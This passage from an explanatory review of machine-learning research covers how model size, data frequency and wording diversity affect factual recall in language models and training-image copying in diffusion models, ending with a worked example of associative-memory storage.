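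When the short entries added 10 percent to the length of the biographies, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model recalled about four times as many birth dates. At 30 percent, facts appeared three times as often and the model recalled 20 times as many. The test sentences were ordinary prose, such as "The composer ... was born on", so the model could apply what it had learned from the short entries to a different format.

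Both remedies change how often each fact appears without changing the model or the biographies' share of the text, so their results support the theory. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites work by Ye and colleagues, who also found that pruning the training data can help a model use limited capacity better.

### Capitals and sums in tiny networks

A different kind of threshold can appear when a network is too small to store what it is trained on. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained four transformers, ranging from about 1,500 to 10.6 million parameters, that read and write one character at a time. One task was to memorize 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y". The other was to add and subtract numbers from 0 to 9, with four problems left out of training: 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5.

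| Parameters in the arithmetic network | Unseen problems solved | Capitals recalled by a network of the same design |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 4 of 4 | 8% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 4 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 4 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 4 | 100% |

Barron and White conclude that small networks have to learn rules because they can't memorize, while larger ones memorize and fail to learn the rules. When they trained networks on both tasks together, none solved the unseen problems. The smallest network got worse at both tasks, scoring 31 percent on addition, 39 percent on subtraction and 2 percent on capitals. The two largest memorized all the training material.

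The experiment gives reasonable evidence that a network can be too small to learn 50 facts. At 2 bits per parameter, the smallest capitals network could hold about 77 bits per sentence. That is roughly enough for 16 random letters, little more than a country and its capital need. A network about three times larger learned all 50.

The evidence for a general trade-off between recall and rules is much weaker. The researchers gave each network ten attempts at each unseen problem, but there were only four such problems, and repeated attempts do not add new ones. They also tested each network every 250 training steps and reported its best result, which favours a network that succeeds only some of the time. On problems with numbers up to 19, the smallest network scored 0 percent on addition and about 5 percent on subtraction. This is unsurprising, because it had never seen two-digit numbers in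 the questions, but it suggests that the network had not learned arithmetic in general.

The networks differed in more than size. The largest had six layers instead of one, and its learning rate was a thousand times lower. Barron and White repeated the experiments with the same weight decay for all networks and no dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). They got similar results, but depth and learning rate still differed between the networks.

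The larger networks had only 196 different sums to learn from, few enough to memorize easily. With more varied examples, a large network is more likely to learn a rule. Gu and colleagues' model with 70 million parameters, for example, learned a rule for finding the largest of 30 numbers. Diffusion models also move from copying to generalizing as their training sets grow. In Wang and colleagues' study, larger Pythia models improved at both trivia and translation. Barron and White's result may therefore be due more to the very small dataset than to the size of the networks.

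### A separate threshold for each fact

In Gu and colleagues' main experiments, every person appeared equally often, so all the facts became worth learning at about the same model size. In ordinary text, some facts are thousands of times more common than others, and the common ones become worth learning at smaller model sizes than the rare ones. Many small jumps at different sizes add up to a gradual rise in recall, like the one in released models.

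Gu and colleagues found signs of this in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. They used PopQA questions to estimate how popular a subject had to be for a model to answer 60 percent of questions correctly. This threshold generally fell as a power of model size, at a different rate in each family. Popularity was measured by page views, which only approximate how often a fact appears in training text.

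A model's threshold gives only a rough estimate of its size. Based on a fit across 30 models, GPT-4's threshold gave an estimated size of 514 billion parameters, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

Broader surveys of released models also point to gradual improvement. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang compared thousands of open models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp jump with size on any benchmark. Most of these benchmarks test reasoning or instruction following as well as knowledge, so they give only indirect evidence about recall.

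The training text can matter more than a model's size. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on Persian questions in BIG-bench, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. They suggest PaLM's larger share of multilingual training text may be one reason, though the models also differed in design.

Recall of a set of equally common facts can appear suddenly at a certain model size. That size depends on how often each fact appears in the training data and what else the model has to learn, so there is no single size at which factual recall begins.

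## When image generators copy their training images

An image generator can store a particular training image, much as a language model can store a fact. Researchers can detect this quite directly by comparing each generated image with the whole training set. Most of this work is on diffusion models. Their counterpart to recall is copying, which means generating an image almost identical to one in the training data.

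Copying is verbatim memorization rather than knowledge of a fact. An image generator would come closer to knowledge if it correctly drew Florence's cathedral from an angle missing from its training photographs, but tests for copying do not check for this. Many of the experiments also use models that generate images without any request, so an invented face counts as a success if it looks realistic, whereas a birthday invented in answer to a question is an error.

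### How to recognize a copy

Yoon and colleagues proposed the most common test in 2023. It finds the two training images closest to the generated one, usually by comparing pixel values. The generated image counts as a copy if

distance to the nearest ÷ distance to the second nearest < 1/3

Distances of 2 and 10 give a ratio of 0.2, so the image counts as a copy, while distances of 6 and 10 give 0.6, so it counts as new. The ratio helps because some images, such as those with plain backgrounds, are close to many others, so a small distance alone is weak evidence of copying.

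The test can miss copies of duplicated images. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, a near-perfect copy is about equally close to both, so the ratio is close to 1. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, instead use a separate network to convert images into lists of features, and count a generated image as a copy if its features are similar enough to those of a training image.

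### Why the lowest training loss means copying

During training, a diffusion model receives a noisy version of a training image,

y = αx + σz

where x is the image, z is random noise, and α and σ set how much of each is present. The model estimates x, and its loss is the squared error, averaged over images and noise levels. The estimate with the lowest squared error is the average of all the images that could have produced y, weighted by how likely each one is. Because the training loss covers only the N images in the training set, the best possible estimate is

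D(y) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

where each weight wᵢ is proportional to

exp(−‖y − αxᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

and the weights add up to one. This is the memorizing denoiser.

Suppose the training set consists of two numbers, −1 and 1. The formula then simplifies to

D(y) = tanh(αy / σ²)

The table shows the estimate for a noisy value of 0.3, with α² + σ² = 1.

| Noise, σ | Weight on 1 | Weight on −1 | Estimate |
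|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 36% | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 79% | 21% | 0.58 |
| 0.28 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.999 |

With a lot of noise, either number could have produced 0.3, so the estimate lies between them, but as the noise decreases, almost all the weight goes to the closer number. Generation moves from high noise to low noise, so it ends at −1 or 1 unless the value stays at exactly 0, which is improbable. Even if the two training numbers came from a source that produces every number between −1 and 1, this model would never generate 0.5.

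The same happens with thousands of images. A model that reached the lowest possible training loss would generate only training images, unless the training set were astronomically large. Diffusion models that generate new images therefore must not reach this minimum. Marion and Wu sort the proposed explanations into three groups: the network may be too small to reach it, training may stop before reaching it or follow a path that avoids copying, or the network's design may favour general solutions. For example, convolutional networks apply the same operations at every position in an image, which may make them combine local patterns in new ways.

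### A predicted crossover in model size

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues studied how model size affects memorization in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), using a setting simple enough for exact calculations. Their data come from K clusters of points, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread around its centre. The model is also a mixture of such clusters, but it has M of them and learns their centres and common spread by gradient descent. It can match the true source exactly when M equals K. If M instead equals the number of training points, N, the model can place a zero-width cluster on every point and become the memorizing denoiser.

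For sizes in between, Buchanan and colleagues define a partially memorizing denoiser, which stores only M of the training points. They propose that a trained model copies when this denoiser has a lower training loss than one that uses the true clusters. This resembles the capacity allocation account of language models, in which a model stores facts once doing so lowers the loss more than other uses of its capacity.

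Both denoisers do worse than full memorization. The generalizing one knows the clusters but not which training point produced a noisy input. The partially memorizing one is accurate for the points it has stored and returns the wrong point for the others. In high dimensions, and in units of the total variance within a cluster, their extra losses at a given noise level are roughly

generalizing: 1 / (1 + R)

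partially memorizing: C × (1 − M/N)

where R is the variance of the signal within a cluster divided by the variance of the noise, and C is a constant between 1 and 2. If R is 4 and C is 1, the generalizing denoiser has an extra loss of 0.2. The partially memorizing one matches it when 20 percent of the training points are missing. For 1,000 training points, copying therefore gives the lower loss once the model has more than 800 clusters.

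The real loss averages over many noise levels, so the crossover depends on how much weight each level receives. For any fixed weighting, the theory predicts that the crossover grows in proportion to N. To test this, Buchanan and colleagues trained models with different values of N, K and M and different numbers of dimensions. They recorded the smallest M at which at least half of the generated points were copies. They then chose the weighting that best matched these results, which put the crossover at

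M ≈ 0.8 N

On average, this was within one or two clusters of the measured value, including in settings they had not used to choose the weighting.

The result supports the proposed link between copying and training loss, but the theory predicted only the straight line, and the figure of 0.8 came from fitting the weighting to the experiments. These models are also much simpler than neural networks, because each cluster can hold exactly one training point. In a neural network, no group of parameters corresponds so neatly to one image. Buchanan and colleagues found a similar transition with artificial pictures of coloured clothing, but again used mixtures of clusters as models.

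### Models learn to generalize before they copy

A network large enough to copy its training images may still generate new ones if training stops early enough. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces. A U-Net shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, and its width is the number of features it computes at each position.

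In a network with 4 million parameters, the generated faces approached their best quality after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copying started after about 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. By these figures, the two times would coincide at roughly 330 images. With more images, the model goes through a period when it generates good new faces and no copies, and this period grows with the training set.

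Wider networks learned to generate good faces sooner and copied training images sooner, with both times shortened in the same proportion. The training-set size at which the two times coincide therefore stayed about the same among networks with 1 million to 16 million parameters.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same pattern in networks with about 500 million parameters. They trained the networks on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. After 262,144 training steps, about 1 percent of the images generated by the model trained on 16,384 images were copies, compared with 100 percent for the smaller sets. That model's image quality was best, and it produced no copies, when training was stopped just as copying began.

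In another experiment, they trained two models on sets of 2,048 faces with no images in common and gave both the same starting noise. Early in training, the models generated nearly identical faces. Once copying began, each model's output moved towards its own training set. This is good evidence that the early output reflected features that both sets shared.

Favero and colleagues attribute the delay to how little each image contributes to the loss. To copy an image, the network has to learn a sharp correction that applies only to noisy inputs very close to that image. With P training images, each such correction affects about 1/P of the loss, so gradient descent learns it at a rate proportional to 1/P. Features that many images share, such as the outline of a face, affect a fixed share of the loss regardless of the training set's size. A calculation for kernel regression, a simplified form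 of learning, gives a lower limit on copying time that grows in proportion to P.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying still started later with more images when they used the whole training set at every step, so that models saw every image equally often. With a fixed number of images per step, a model trained on a larger set sees each image less often, which could have explained the delay. Favero and colleagues also found that changing the number of images per step hardly affected when copying began.

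Marion and Wu found the opposite in U-Nets trained on CIFAR-10. When they doubled the number of images per step, copying began after about half as many steps, which suggests that the number of times each image is used in training does matter. They used between 16 and 128 images per step and a common training method called Adam, while Bonnaire and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent with momentum. These differences may explain the conflict, but neither study settles it. In all three studies, the number of steps before copying grew in proportion to the size of the training set.

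### Is the limit size or time?

The two accounts are compatible. Bonnaire and colleagues propose that a network of a given size can't copy a large enough training set, however long it trains, and that it can copy a smaller one only if it trains for long enough. It is hard to tell which limit applies in a particular experiment.

In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026), Pai, Stančević and colleagues trained networks with 6.7 million to 83 million parameters on 10 to 100,000 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They fitted a critical training-set size for each network. About half of the generated images were copies when the training set was a quarter of the critical size, and none were copies when it was slightly above that size. The critical size grew roughly in proportion to the network's width.

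Pai and colleagues also predicted how often their largest network would copy, using only results from the three smaller ones, and the predictions closely matched the measurements across training-set sizes. Size therefore has a regular effect on copying, but this does not show that the smaller networks lacked capacity. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, copying time was proportional to the number of images divided by the width. By this rule, if networks of different widths train for equally long, the critical training-set size should also grow in proportion to width.

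Other experiments confirm that larger networks copy more when training time is limited. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) describes U-Nets that reconstruct faces from degraded versions, all trained for 200,000 steps. With 8,192 training images and moderately noisy inputs, 69 percent of the narrowest network's outputs were copies, and doubling the width made copying the norm. With 32,768 images, the narrowest network produced no copies. In *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026), halving a U-Net's width from 128 to 64 nearly eliminated copying throughout training.

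Longer training does not always make up for a smaller network. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on 20,000 different strings of symbols from an artificial grammar. Within 4,000 passes through the data, a network of width 4,096 was copying over 95 percent of its output. A network of width 256 barely reached 10 percent after 100,000 passes.

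If copying time were proportional to one over the width, the narrow network would have needed 16 times as long, or about 64,000 passes, to reach 95 percent. The much larger gap suggests that the network was close to a limit on what it could copy. Yet it may have had enough room for the strings. The grammar allows about 6.4 billion strings, so each takes at most 33 bits to specify, and all 20,000 take about 650,000 bits. A network four times as wide has 25 million parameters, so the narrow one probably has about 1.6 million. At the 2 bits per parameter found in language models, it could hold about 3.2 million bits. The 2-bit figure may not apply to diffusion models, which also have to use what they store at every noise level.

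In Marion and Wu's experiments, which used models with 3 million to 201 million parameters, larger models started copying sooner but generated better images before that point. Adding training images also improved quality but delayed copying. A single ratio of model size to data therefore can't describe both copying and quality. Marion and Wu argue that large training sets and limited training time largely explain why diffusion models in practical use rarely copy. Even rare copying matters for privacy and copyright, and researchers have extracted training images from models such as Stable Diffusion.

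### Between copying and generalizing

As the training set grows, some models pass through a stage in which they repeatedly generate images that are not in the training set. Pham's *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) compares this with associative memory, a type of network that stores patterns and returns the closest one when given a damaged version. When such a network holds too many patterns, it also starts to return blends that were never stored, called spurious patterns. Pham and colleagues first reported the counterparts of these patterns in diffusion models in *Memorization to Generalization* (2025).

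To find them, Pham generated four times as many images as the training set contained. For each one, he measured the distance to the closest training image and to the closest other generated image.

| Type of image | Close to a training image | Close to another generated image |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | yes | not needed |
| Spurious pattern | no | yes |
| New image | no | no |

On four image collections, the share of spurious patterns rose as copying declined, then fell as new images became typical. On CIFAR-10, wider networks went through this transition at larger training-set sizes. Generating eight times as many images as the training set contained revealed more spurious patterns, so the number found depends partly on the method.

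The stages are easier to see in a model that Pham trained on two-dimensional points from a circle. With two training points, the model returned those two. With nine, it also settled on points that were not in the training data. With 1,000, it generated points all around the circle, which is the correct general pattern.

A model can also retain training images without copying them, so a copy rate of zero does not prove that it has stored none. In *From Modes to Memories* (2026), a diffusion model trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images generated no detectable copies. But when researchers started its noise-removal process near a training image, they still found signs that the process was drawn back to that image. Language models similarly encode some facts that they fail to recall.

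Whole-image tests also miss partial copying. In Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments, models reproduced long pieces of training strings before they copied any complete string. They also began to overuse the most common pieces, and this stage lasted longer in smaller networks. The first complete strings they copied were usually made of common pieces, even though every string appeared only once in the data. The researchers also found that a model trained on 10,000 celebrity faces copied faces with common combinations of features earlier than unusual ones.

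### Copied images and recalled facts

Larger language models and image generators store more individual items from their training data. This usually helps with factual recall, because a model can't infer Conti's birthplace from general patterns. But an image generator can produce a convincing new face from what many faces have in common, so it doesn't need to store any particular face.

More data suppresses copying while repetition strengthens recall, and an example's share of the training loss explains both effects. Adding different images reduces each image's share, so the network learns its details more slowly, while repeating a fact increases that fact's share. Adding unrelated text to a language model's training data has the same effect as adding new images, and Gu and colleagues found that it can keep a model from learning a set of facts at all. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite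 earlier work showing that duplicated images are easier to extract from diffusion models.

The difference depends on whether the additional data repeats the item that researchers are testing for, not on the type of data. When Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on short passages from Wikipedia, copying again started later as the number of passages grew. Ten differently worded sentences about Conti's birthplace give a model ten exposures to the fact but only one to each sentence. More text of this kind can therefore improve recall of the fact while making the model less likely to copy any particular sentence.

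## Building a small model that must learn facts and patterns together

The effect of varied wording on recall is hard to isolate in ordinary text because facts with many paraphrases also tend to appear often. Behnia and colleagues designed an artificial dataset that separates variety of wording from frequency. They presented it in a 2025 workshop paper, *Stats or Facts*, and then in a longer paper, *Facts in Stats*, which appeared that October and at the ICML conference in 2026.

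### Two streams in one sequence

Each training sequence mixes two streams of tokens. The statistical stream consists of generic tokens, which stand in for grammar and filler words. A Markov chain generates them, so the probability of each token depends only on the previous generic token. The factual stream is a pair of tokens, a source and its target, such as Conti and Florence. Each source has a randomly assigned target, so the model cannot infer the target from any pattern.

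A template combines a Markov chain with two positions, one in the first half of the sequence for the source and one in the second half for the target. As a short example, suppose sequences have ten tokens, the generic tokens are x, y and z, and one template puts the source third and the target eighth. Its chain might be:

| Previous generic token | Next is x | Next is y | Next is z |
|---|---|---|---|
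| x | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| y | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| z | 70% | 20% | 10% |

This template could produce the sequence

x y Conti z x y z Florence x y

The chain carries on across the fact tokens, so the z after Conti depends on the y before it.

Nichani and colleagues had used a similar task in 2024 to study storage capacity, but their filler tokens were random, so the model had no patterns to learn alongside the facts.

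### Scoring a completion

In a test, the model receives the first half of a sequence and generates the second half. Given "x y Conti z x", it has to produce five more tokens. Behnia and colleagues score the result in three ways.

The position score measures whether fact tokens and generic tokens are in the right places:

position = ½ × (1 if a fact token is in the target's place, otherwise 0) + ½ × (share of the other places that hold generic tokens)

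The fact score is 1 if the correct target is the only fact token in the completion, and 0 otherwise. The target does not have to be in the right place.

| Completion | Position score | Fact score |
|---|---|---|
| y z Florence x y | 100% | 1 |
| y z Rome x y | 100% | 0 |
| y Florence z x y | 37.5% | 1 |
| y z Florence x Rome | 87.5% | 0 |
| y z x y z | 50% | 0 |

The second completion is like a hallucinated birthplace, since it has the right form but the wrong city. The last completion shows that a model can score 50 percent on position without producing any facts.

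The statistics score is a loss, so lower is better. Wherever the model produced a generic token, the researchers take the probabilities q that it gave to the generic tokens and compare them with the chain's true probabilities p:

loss = Σ q ln(q / p)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two match. After y, the chain above gives x, y and z probabilities of 10, 20 and 70 percent. A model that assigns all three equal probability has a loss of 0.32, and one that swaps the probabilities of x and z has a loss of 1.17.

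### The diversity level

The main experiments use 100 source-target pairs, ten templates, three generic tokens and sequences of 50 tokens. The transformer has a width of 32 and four layers, each with four attention heads (separate attention calculations). It trains for 30,000 steps with 64 new sequences per step, so each pair appears about 19,200 times.

The diversity level is the share of templates in which each pair appears during training. At a level of 0.1, Conti and Florence appear together about 19,200 times in a single template. At 0.9, they appear about 2,100 times in each of nine templates. Changing the level changes how pairs and templates are combined, but each pair and each template still appears roughly the same number of times in total.

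Behnia and colleagues then test the model on combinations it saw in training and on unseen ones. In an unseen combination, the pair and the template each appeared in training, but never together. Zucchet and colleagues similarly held back some sentence patterns for each invented person.

### What low and high diversity do

The effect of low diversity depends on what differs between the templates. Behnia and colleagues compared three structures.

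| What differs between the ten templates | Recall at low diversity, unseen combinations | Statistics at low diversity, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Positions only | fails | holds |
| Markov chain only | slightly delayed | fails |
| Positions and Markov chain | fails | fails |

When only the positions differ, the model makes severe factual errors at diversity levels of 0.2 and below. Misplaced targets can't explain these errors, because the fact score doesn't depend on position. When all templates share the same positions, the model has a strong cue to where the fact belongs. It then recalls the fact even at low diversity, but it doesn't reliably continue the right chain. Either recall or grammatical generalization can therefore fail while the other works.

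At low diversity, recall was nearly perfect on the combinations the model saw in training, so a test that reused the training templates would have missed the failure. More training did not correct it, except where the positions were fixed.

High diversity has a different drawback. The model learns more slowly, and in the meantime it scores poorly on both seen and unseen combinations. The best level of diversity therefore depends on when training stops. After about 3,000 steps, intermediate diversity gave the best recall. By 4,000 steps the high-diversity models were still improving, and by 16,000 they had made up for their slow start. The abstract of the ICML version describes the same design and main findings as the abstract of the October version.

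The researchers also ran a harder test, using templates that combined the chain of one training template with the positions of another. Diversity had the same effects, but all scores were lower, and the statistical scores fell the most. A model that handles a familiar template with a new fact may have learned the template as a whole rather than learning its chain and positions separately.

### Would a larger network help?

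Behnia and colleagues repeated the experiments with one-layer and ten-layer models, at a lower learning rate. Deeper models learned faster, and at low diversity they slowly got better at placing facts. They still failed to recall the facts themselves in unseen combinations.

A model of the same size recalls the same pairs perfectly when trained on more diverse data, so the network is large enough for a better solution. That solution works for every combination, so it would also fit the low-diversity data perfectly. But the training loss covers only the combinations in the data, and other solutions fit those equally well. For example, the network can learn that Conti leads to Florence when Conti is in third place. Gradient descent tends to find such a solution when diversity is low.

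A simplified version of the task has three pairs, three templates that differ only in position, and six-token sequences with random filler. A one-layer model reached perfect recall on unseen combinations when each pair appeared in two of the three templates, but failed when each appeared in only one. A four-layer model did better on the low-diversity data but failed with five pairs and five templates. Extra depth can therefore help a model find the general solution on a very small task, but not reliably.

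### Harder patterns slow down facts

At a diversity level of 0.8, where the model can learn everything if it trains long enough, Behnia and colleagues made one stream harder at a time. They raised the number of generic tokens from 3 to 25, made the chain depend on the last two tokens instead of one, raised the number of pairs from 10 to 100, and doubled the sequence length.

A more complex chain slowed the learning of the facts as well as the chain itself. More pairs slowed the learning of the chain, though less strongly. Longer sequences made it harder to find the facts' positions. This held back recall too, because the model learns where a fact goes before it learns which fact it is.

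The chain's effect on recall is the most informative of these results. A larger set of generic tokens delays the learning of facts even though the model sees each pair just as often, so the delay must come from the harder patterns. Slower learning of facts is expected with ten times as many pairs and the same number of steps, because the model sees each pair a tenth as often.

### Which parts of the network fail

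To find out where low diversity does its damage, the researchers took a model trained at a diversity level of 0.9 and transplanted parts of it into a new model. They kept those parts fixed and trained the rest at a level of 0.1. For attention, they copied the weights that the good model gave to each position in a sequence. Both positions and chains differed between the templates. These are the results after 10,000 steps:

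| Parts taken from the good model | Statistics loss | Position score | Fact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 54% | 48% |
| Feed-forward layers | 0.64 | 57% | 37% |
| Unembedding | 0.75 | 59% | 60% |
| Attention | 0.17 | 97% | 32% |
| Embedding | 0.01 | 99% | 5% |
| Attention and unembedding | 0.11 | 99% | 83% |
| Embedding and unembedding | 0.00 | 99% | 89% |
| All three | 0.00 | 100% | 96% |

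The model in the first row often recalls the fact but puts it in the wrong place. With 50-token sequences, a completion with the right target in the wrong place scores 48 percent on position, so an average of 54 percent means that a fact token was in the target's place only about one time in ten.

The loss of 0.74 is also high. If the rows of each chain were drawn uniformly at random, using the wrong template's chain would give an average loss of about 0.67, and assigning equal probabilities to all three tokens would give 0.40. The model probably recognizes the source and continues with the only template in which it has seen that source, which would explain both scores.

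Transplanting either the attention weights or the embedding fixes positions and statistics but makes recall worse. With the good embedding, the model almost always puts a fact token in the right place, but the token is nearly always the wrong fact. Recall recovers only when the model also gets the good unembedding. The unembedding alone raised the fact score midway through training but no longer helped by 30,000 steps.

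A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. Behnia and colleagues froze everything in a trained model except the unembedding, then trained a new one. If the model had been trained on low-diversity data, a new unembedding helped little, even when it was trained on diverse data. If the model had been trained on high-diversity data, it reached perfect scores even when the new unembedding was trained on low-diversity data. But when they let the rest of that model continue training on the low-diversity data, its performance declined. Good internal vectors are thus enough to make up for low-diversity data when only the unembedding is trained, but training the whole model on such data can damage those vectors.

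The unembedding also explains why models learn the facts more slowly at high diversity. When models started with a good unembedding, they learned the facts at about the same speed at all diversity levels between 0.5 and 0.9.

One weakness of the transplants is that both models learned the same 100 pairs, so copying the embedding and unembedding may also copy some of the facts. This is plausible because Basareh and colleagues' small transformers stored most of their facts in the embedding table. Transplanting the attention and unembedding is less open to this objection because the new model still had to learn its own vectors for the sources. That model scored 83 percent.

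Behnia and colleagues also used templates that differed only in position to examine the network's internal vectors at the source's position. At every level of diversity, these vectors clustered mainly by fact, even in unseen combinations, and more diversity weakened the remaining clustering by template. A model trained at low diversity can therefore recognize the source in a new template and still fail to produce its target. The researchers then switched off attention heads one at a time and found that particular heads mattered for particular facts in the high-diversity model, but no head stood out in the low-diversity model.

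### Biographies that models could recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li had found a similar failure at a larger scale, using invented biographies. Models trained on one biography per person could recite it but answered few questions about it correctly. Training on five varied biographies per person fixed this, and their intermediate cases show which kinds of variety matter.

| Biographies in training | Questions answered correctly |
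|---|---|
| One, with sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings in random order | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than rewording them. To explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read an attribute from the model's internal vectors. They fed biographies into the model and checked at what point the probe could identify the employer.

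With one biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for guessing. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent only at the last token before the employer. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the name together with the birth date, city, university and major that always came before it. A question supplies only the name, so the model does not recall the employer. With five shuffled biographies per person, the probe identified all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them had appeared, so the model had linked them to the name itself.

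This is the same problem as in the smaller design, where the model ties the target to the combination of source and template. A larger network did not solve it in either case. Allen-Zhu and Li's largest model in this experiment, with 682 million parameters, still failed after seeing each person 1,350 times. Unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's models, Behnia and colleagues' models never train on questions, so their result shows that the failure can arise in pretraining alone.

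But not every fact needs varied wording. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", with five varied biographies each, and taught the model to answer questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. In another experiment, they mixed questions about half of the people into the training data from the start. The model then answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half correctly, again with one biography per person.

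These results suggest that a model mainly needs evidence that facts seen in one context also apply in others, and that it can get this evidence from other facts of the same kind. At a diversity level of 0.1, Behnia and colleagues' data contain no such evidence, because no pair appears in two templates. Their design would allow some pairs to be more varied than others, but they left this for future work.

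### Varied wording in pretrained models

Language models already trained on ordinary text respond to variety in much the same way. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. One fact was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The researchers presented each fact either as one statement in two fixed formats or as 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

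The researchers marked the answers twice. Strict marking required the right conclusion, for instance that a Zorvathine container would melt if it held liquid nitrogen. Lenient marking also accepted answers that only stated the fact. After training on repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state a fact they couldn't apply. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. More repetition did not consistently help the models apply the facts. Training on varied questions that asked only for the fact, with no worked applications, still reduced the gap from 27 to 5 points, so the models had not simply seen the conclusions in training.

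Training on varied examples also helped the model retain facts it had already learned. After the 4-billion-parameter model learned 20 facts one after another, it correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first 19 when all the training had used repeated statements, and 46 percent when it had used varied examples. In a separate experiment, accuracy on an earlier fact was 8 to 9 percent after the model learned ten later facts from repeated statements, and 44 to 48 percent after it learned ten from varied examples. How the model had learned the earlier fact had no clear effect. The forgetting caused by repeated statements resembles the damage that low-diversity data did to Behnia and colleagues' well-trained small model.

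The models retained much of what they seemed to forget. When a model had learned a fact from repeated statements but failed every question about it, the log probability of the original statement had typically kept about 69 percent of its initial gain.

Variety can also improve recall more than repetition when the amount of text is fixed. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that recall improved when researchers replaced repeated documents with different presentations of the same knowledge, without adding any tokens. These presentations could explain the subject from another angle or just change the wording.

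### What the small design leaves out

All 100 pairs appear equally often, but facts in ordinary text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the most common. *Cram Less to Fit More*, also presented at ICML in 2026, reports that models store fewer facts than their capacity allows when the training data contains more facts than they can hold, and that uneven frequencies make this worse. The current small design can't show either effect.

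Each source also has only one target, so the name Conti is enough to determine the answer. With real people, the model must also infer whether the text is about a birthplace or an employer. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to 256 subjects with eight attributes each. Each type of attribute has its own Markov chain, which generates the filler tokens between subject and attribute, so the filler indicates which type comes next. A two-layer transformer learned to recall the right attribute, and was more accurate when the chains were more distinct or the filler was longer.

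The extension revealed a failure that the original could not show. Vasudeva and colleagues gave the model a list without filler, such as "Niagara Falls, Canada; Colosseum, Italy; Parthenon", where the examples show that the next word should be a country. Accuracy was close to zero, although the model had learned the facts. After further training on such lists for half of the subjects, the model succeeded on the other half too. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment with invented pairs of names, the brief training gave the model a new way to reach facts it had already stored.

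The grammar is far simpler than that of any natural language. Each template has one fixed place for the target, and every source and target is a single token. The main experiments use three generic tokens, and each depends only on the one before it. Real sentences have phrases within phrases, their words carry hints about the facts, and a birthplace can appear wherever the grammar allows.

Finally, facts and patterns do not compete for capacity. The network has about 62,000 parameters, enough for about 124,000 bits at 2 bits per parameter, and the 100 pairs contain fewer than 700 bits. This helps when studying diversity, because a lack of capacity can't explain the failures. But it also prevents the design from reproducing the size threshold that Gu and colleagues found, which depends on a model having too little capacity for everything in its data. Barron and White's smallest network was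 short of capacity, but their capitals always appeared in the same sentence pattern, so that experiment could not test diversity.

Adding more pairs would not make capacity scarce, because each pair brings two new tokens, each with 32 numbers in the embedding and 32 in the unembedding. Those 128 parameters can store about 256 bits, while identifying one target among 1,000 takes only 10 bits. Making facts and patterns compete for capacity would require narrower vectors or names built from several shared tokens, as in ordinary text.

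## How a network's weights store a fact and return it

Behnia and colleagues' transplants showed which parts of a small network matter for recall, but not how its weights can store the link between Conti and Florence. The simplest explanation is that they act as an associative memory, a set of weights that returns a stored output vector when given the matching input vector. Teuvo Kohonen and others described such memories in 1972, and theorists now use them to model transformer layers.

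### Two facts in two dimensions

Give each composer and each city a vector of two numbers:

| Subject | Vector | Answer | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti | (1, 0) | Florence | (0, 1) |
| Mozart | (0, 1) | Salzburg | (1, 0) |

A fact is stored as the outer product of the answer and the subject, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the answer times the j-th number of the subject. For Conti and Florence, the rows are (0, 0) and (1, 0). For Mozart and Salzburg, they are (0, 1) and (0, 0). Adding the two matrices gives the memory, W, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

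To recall a fact, multiply W by the subject's vector. Each number in the result is the dot product of one row with that vector, meaning that matching numbers are multiplied and the products added up. For Conti, this gives

(0×1 + 1×0, 1×1 + 0×0) = (0, 1)

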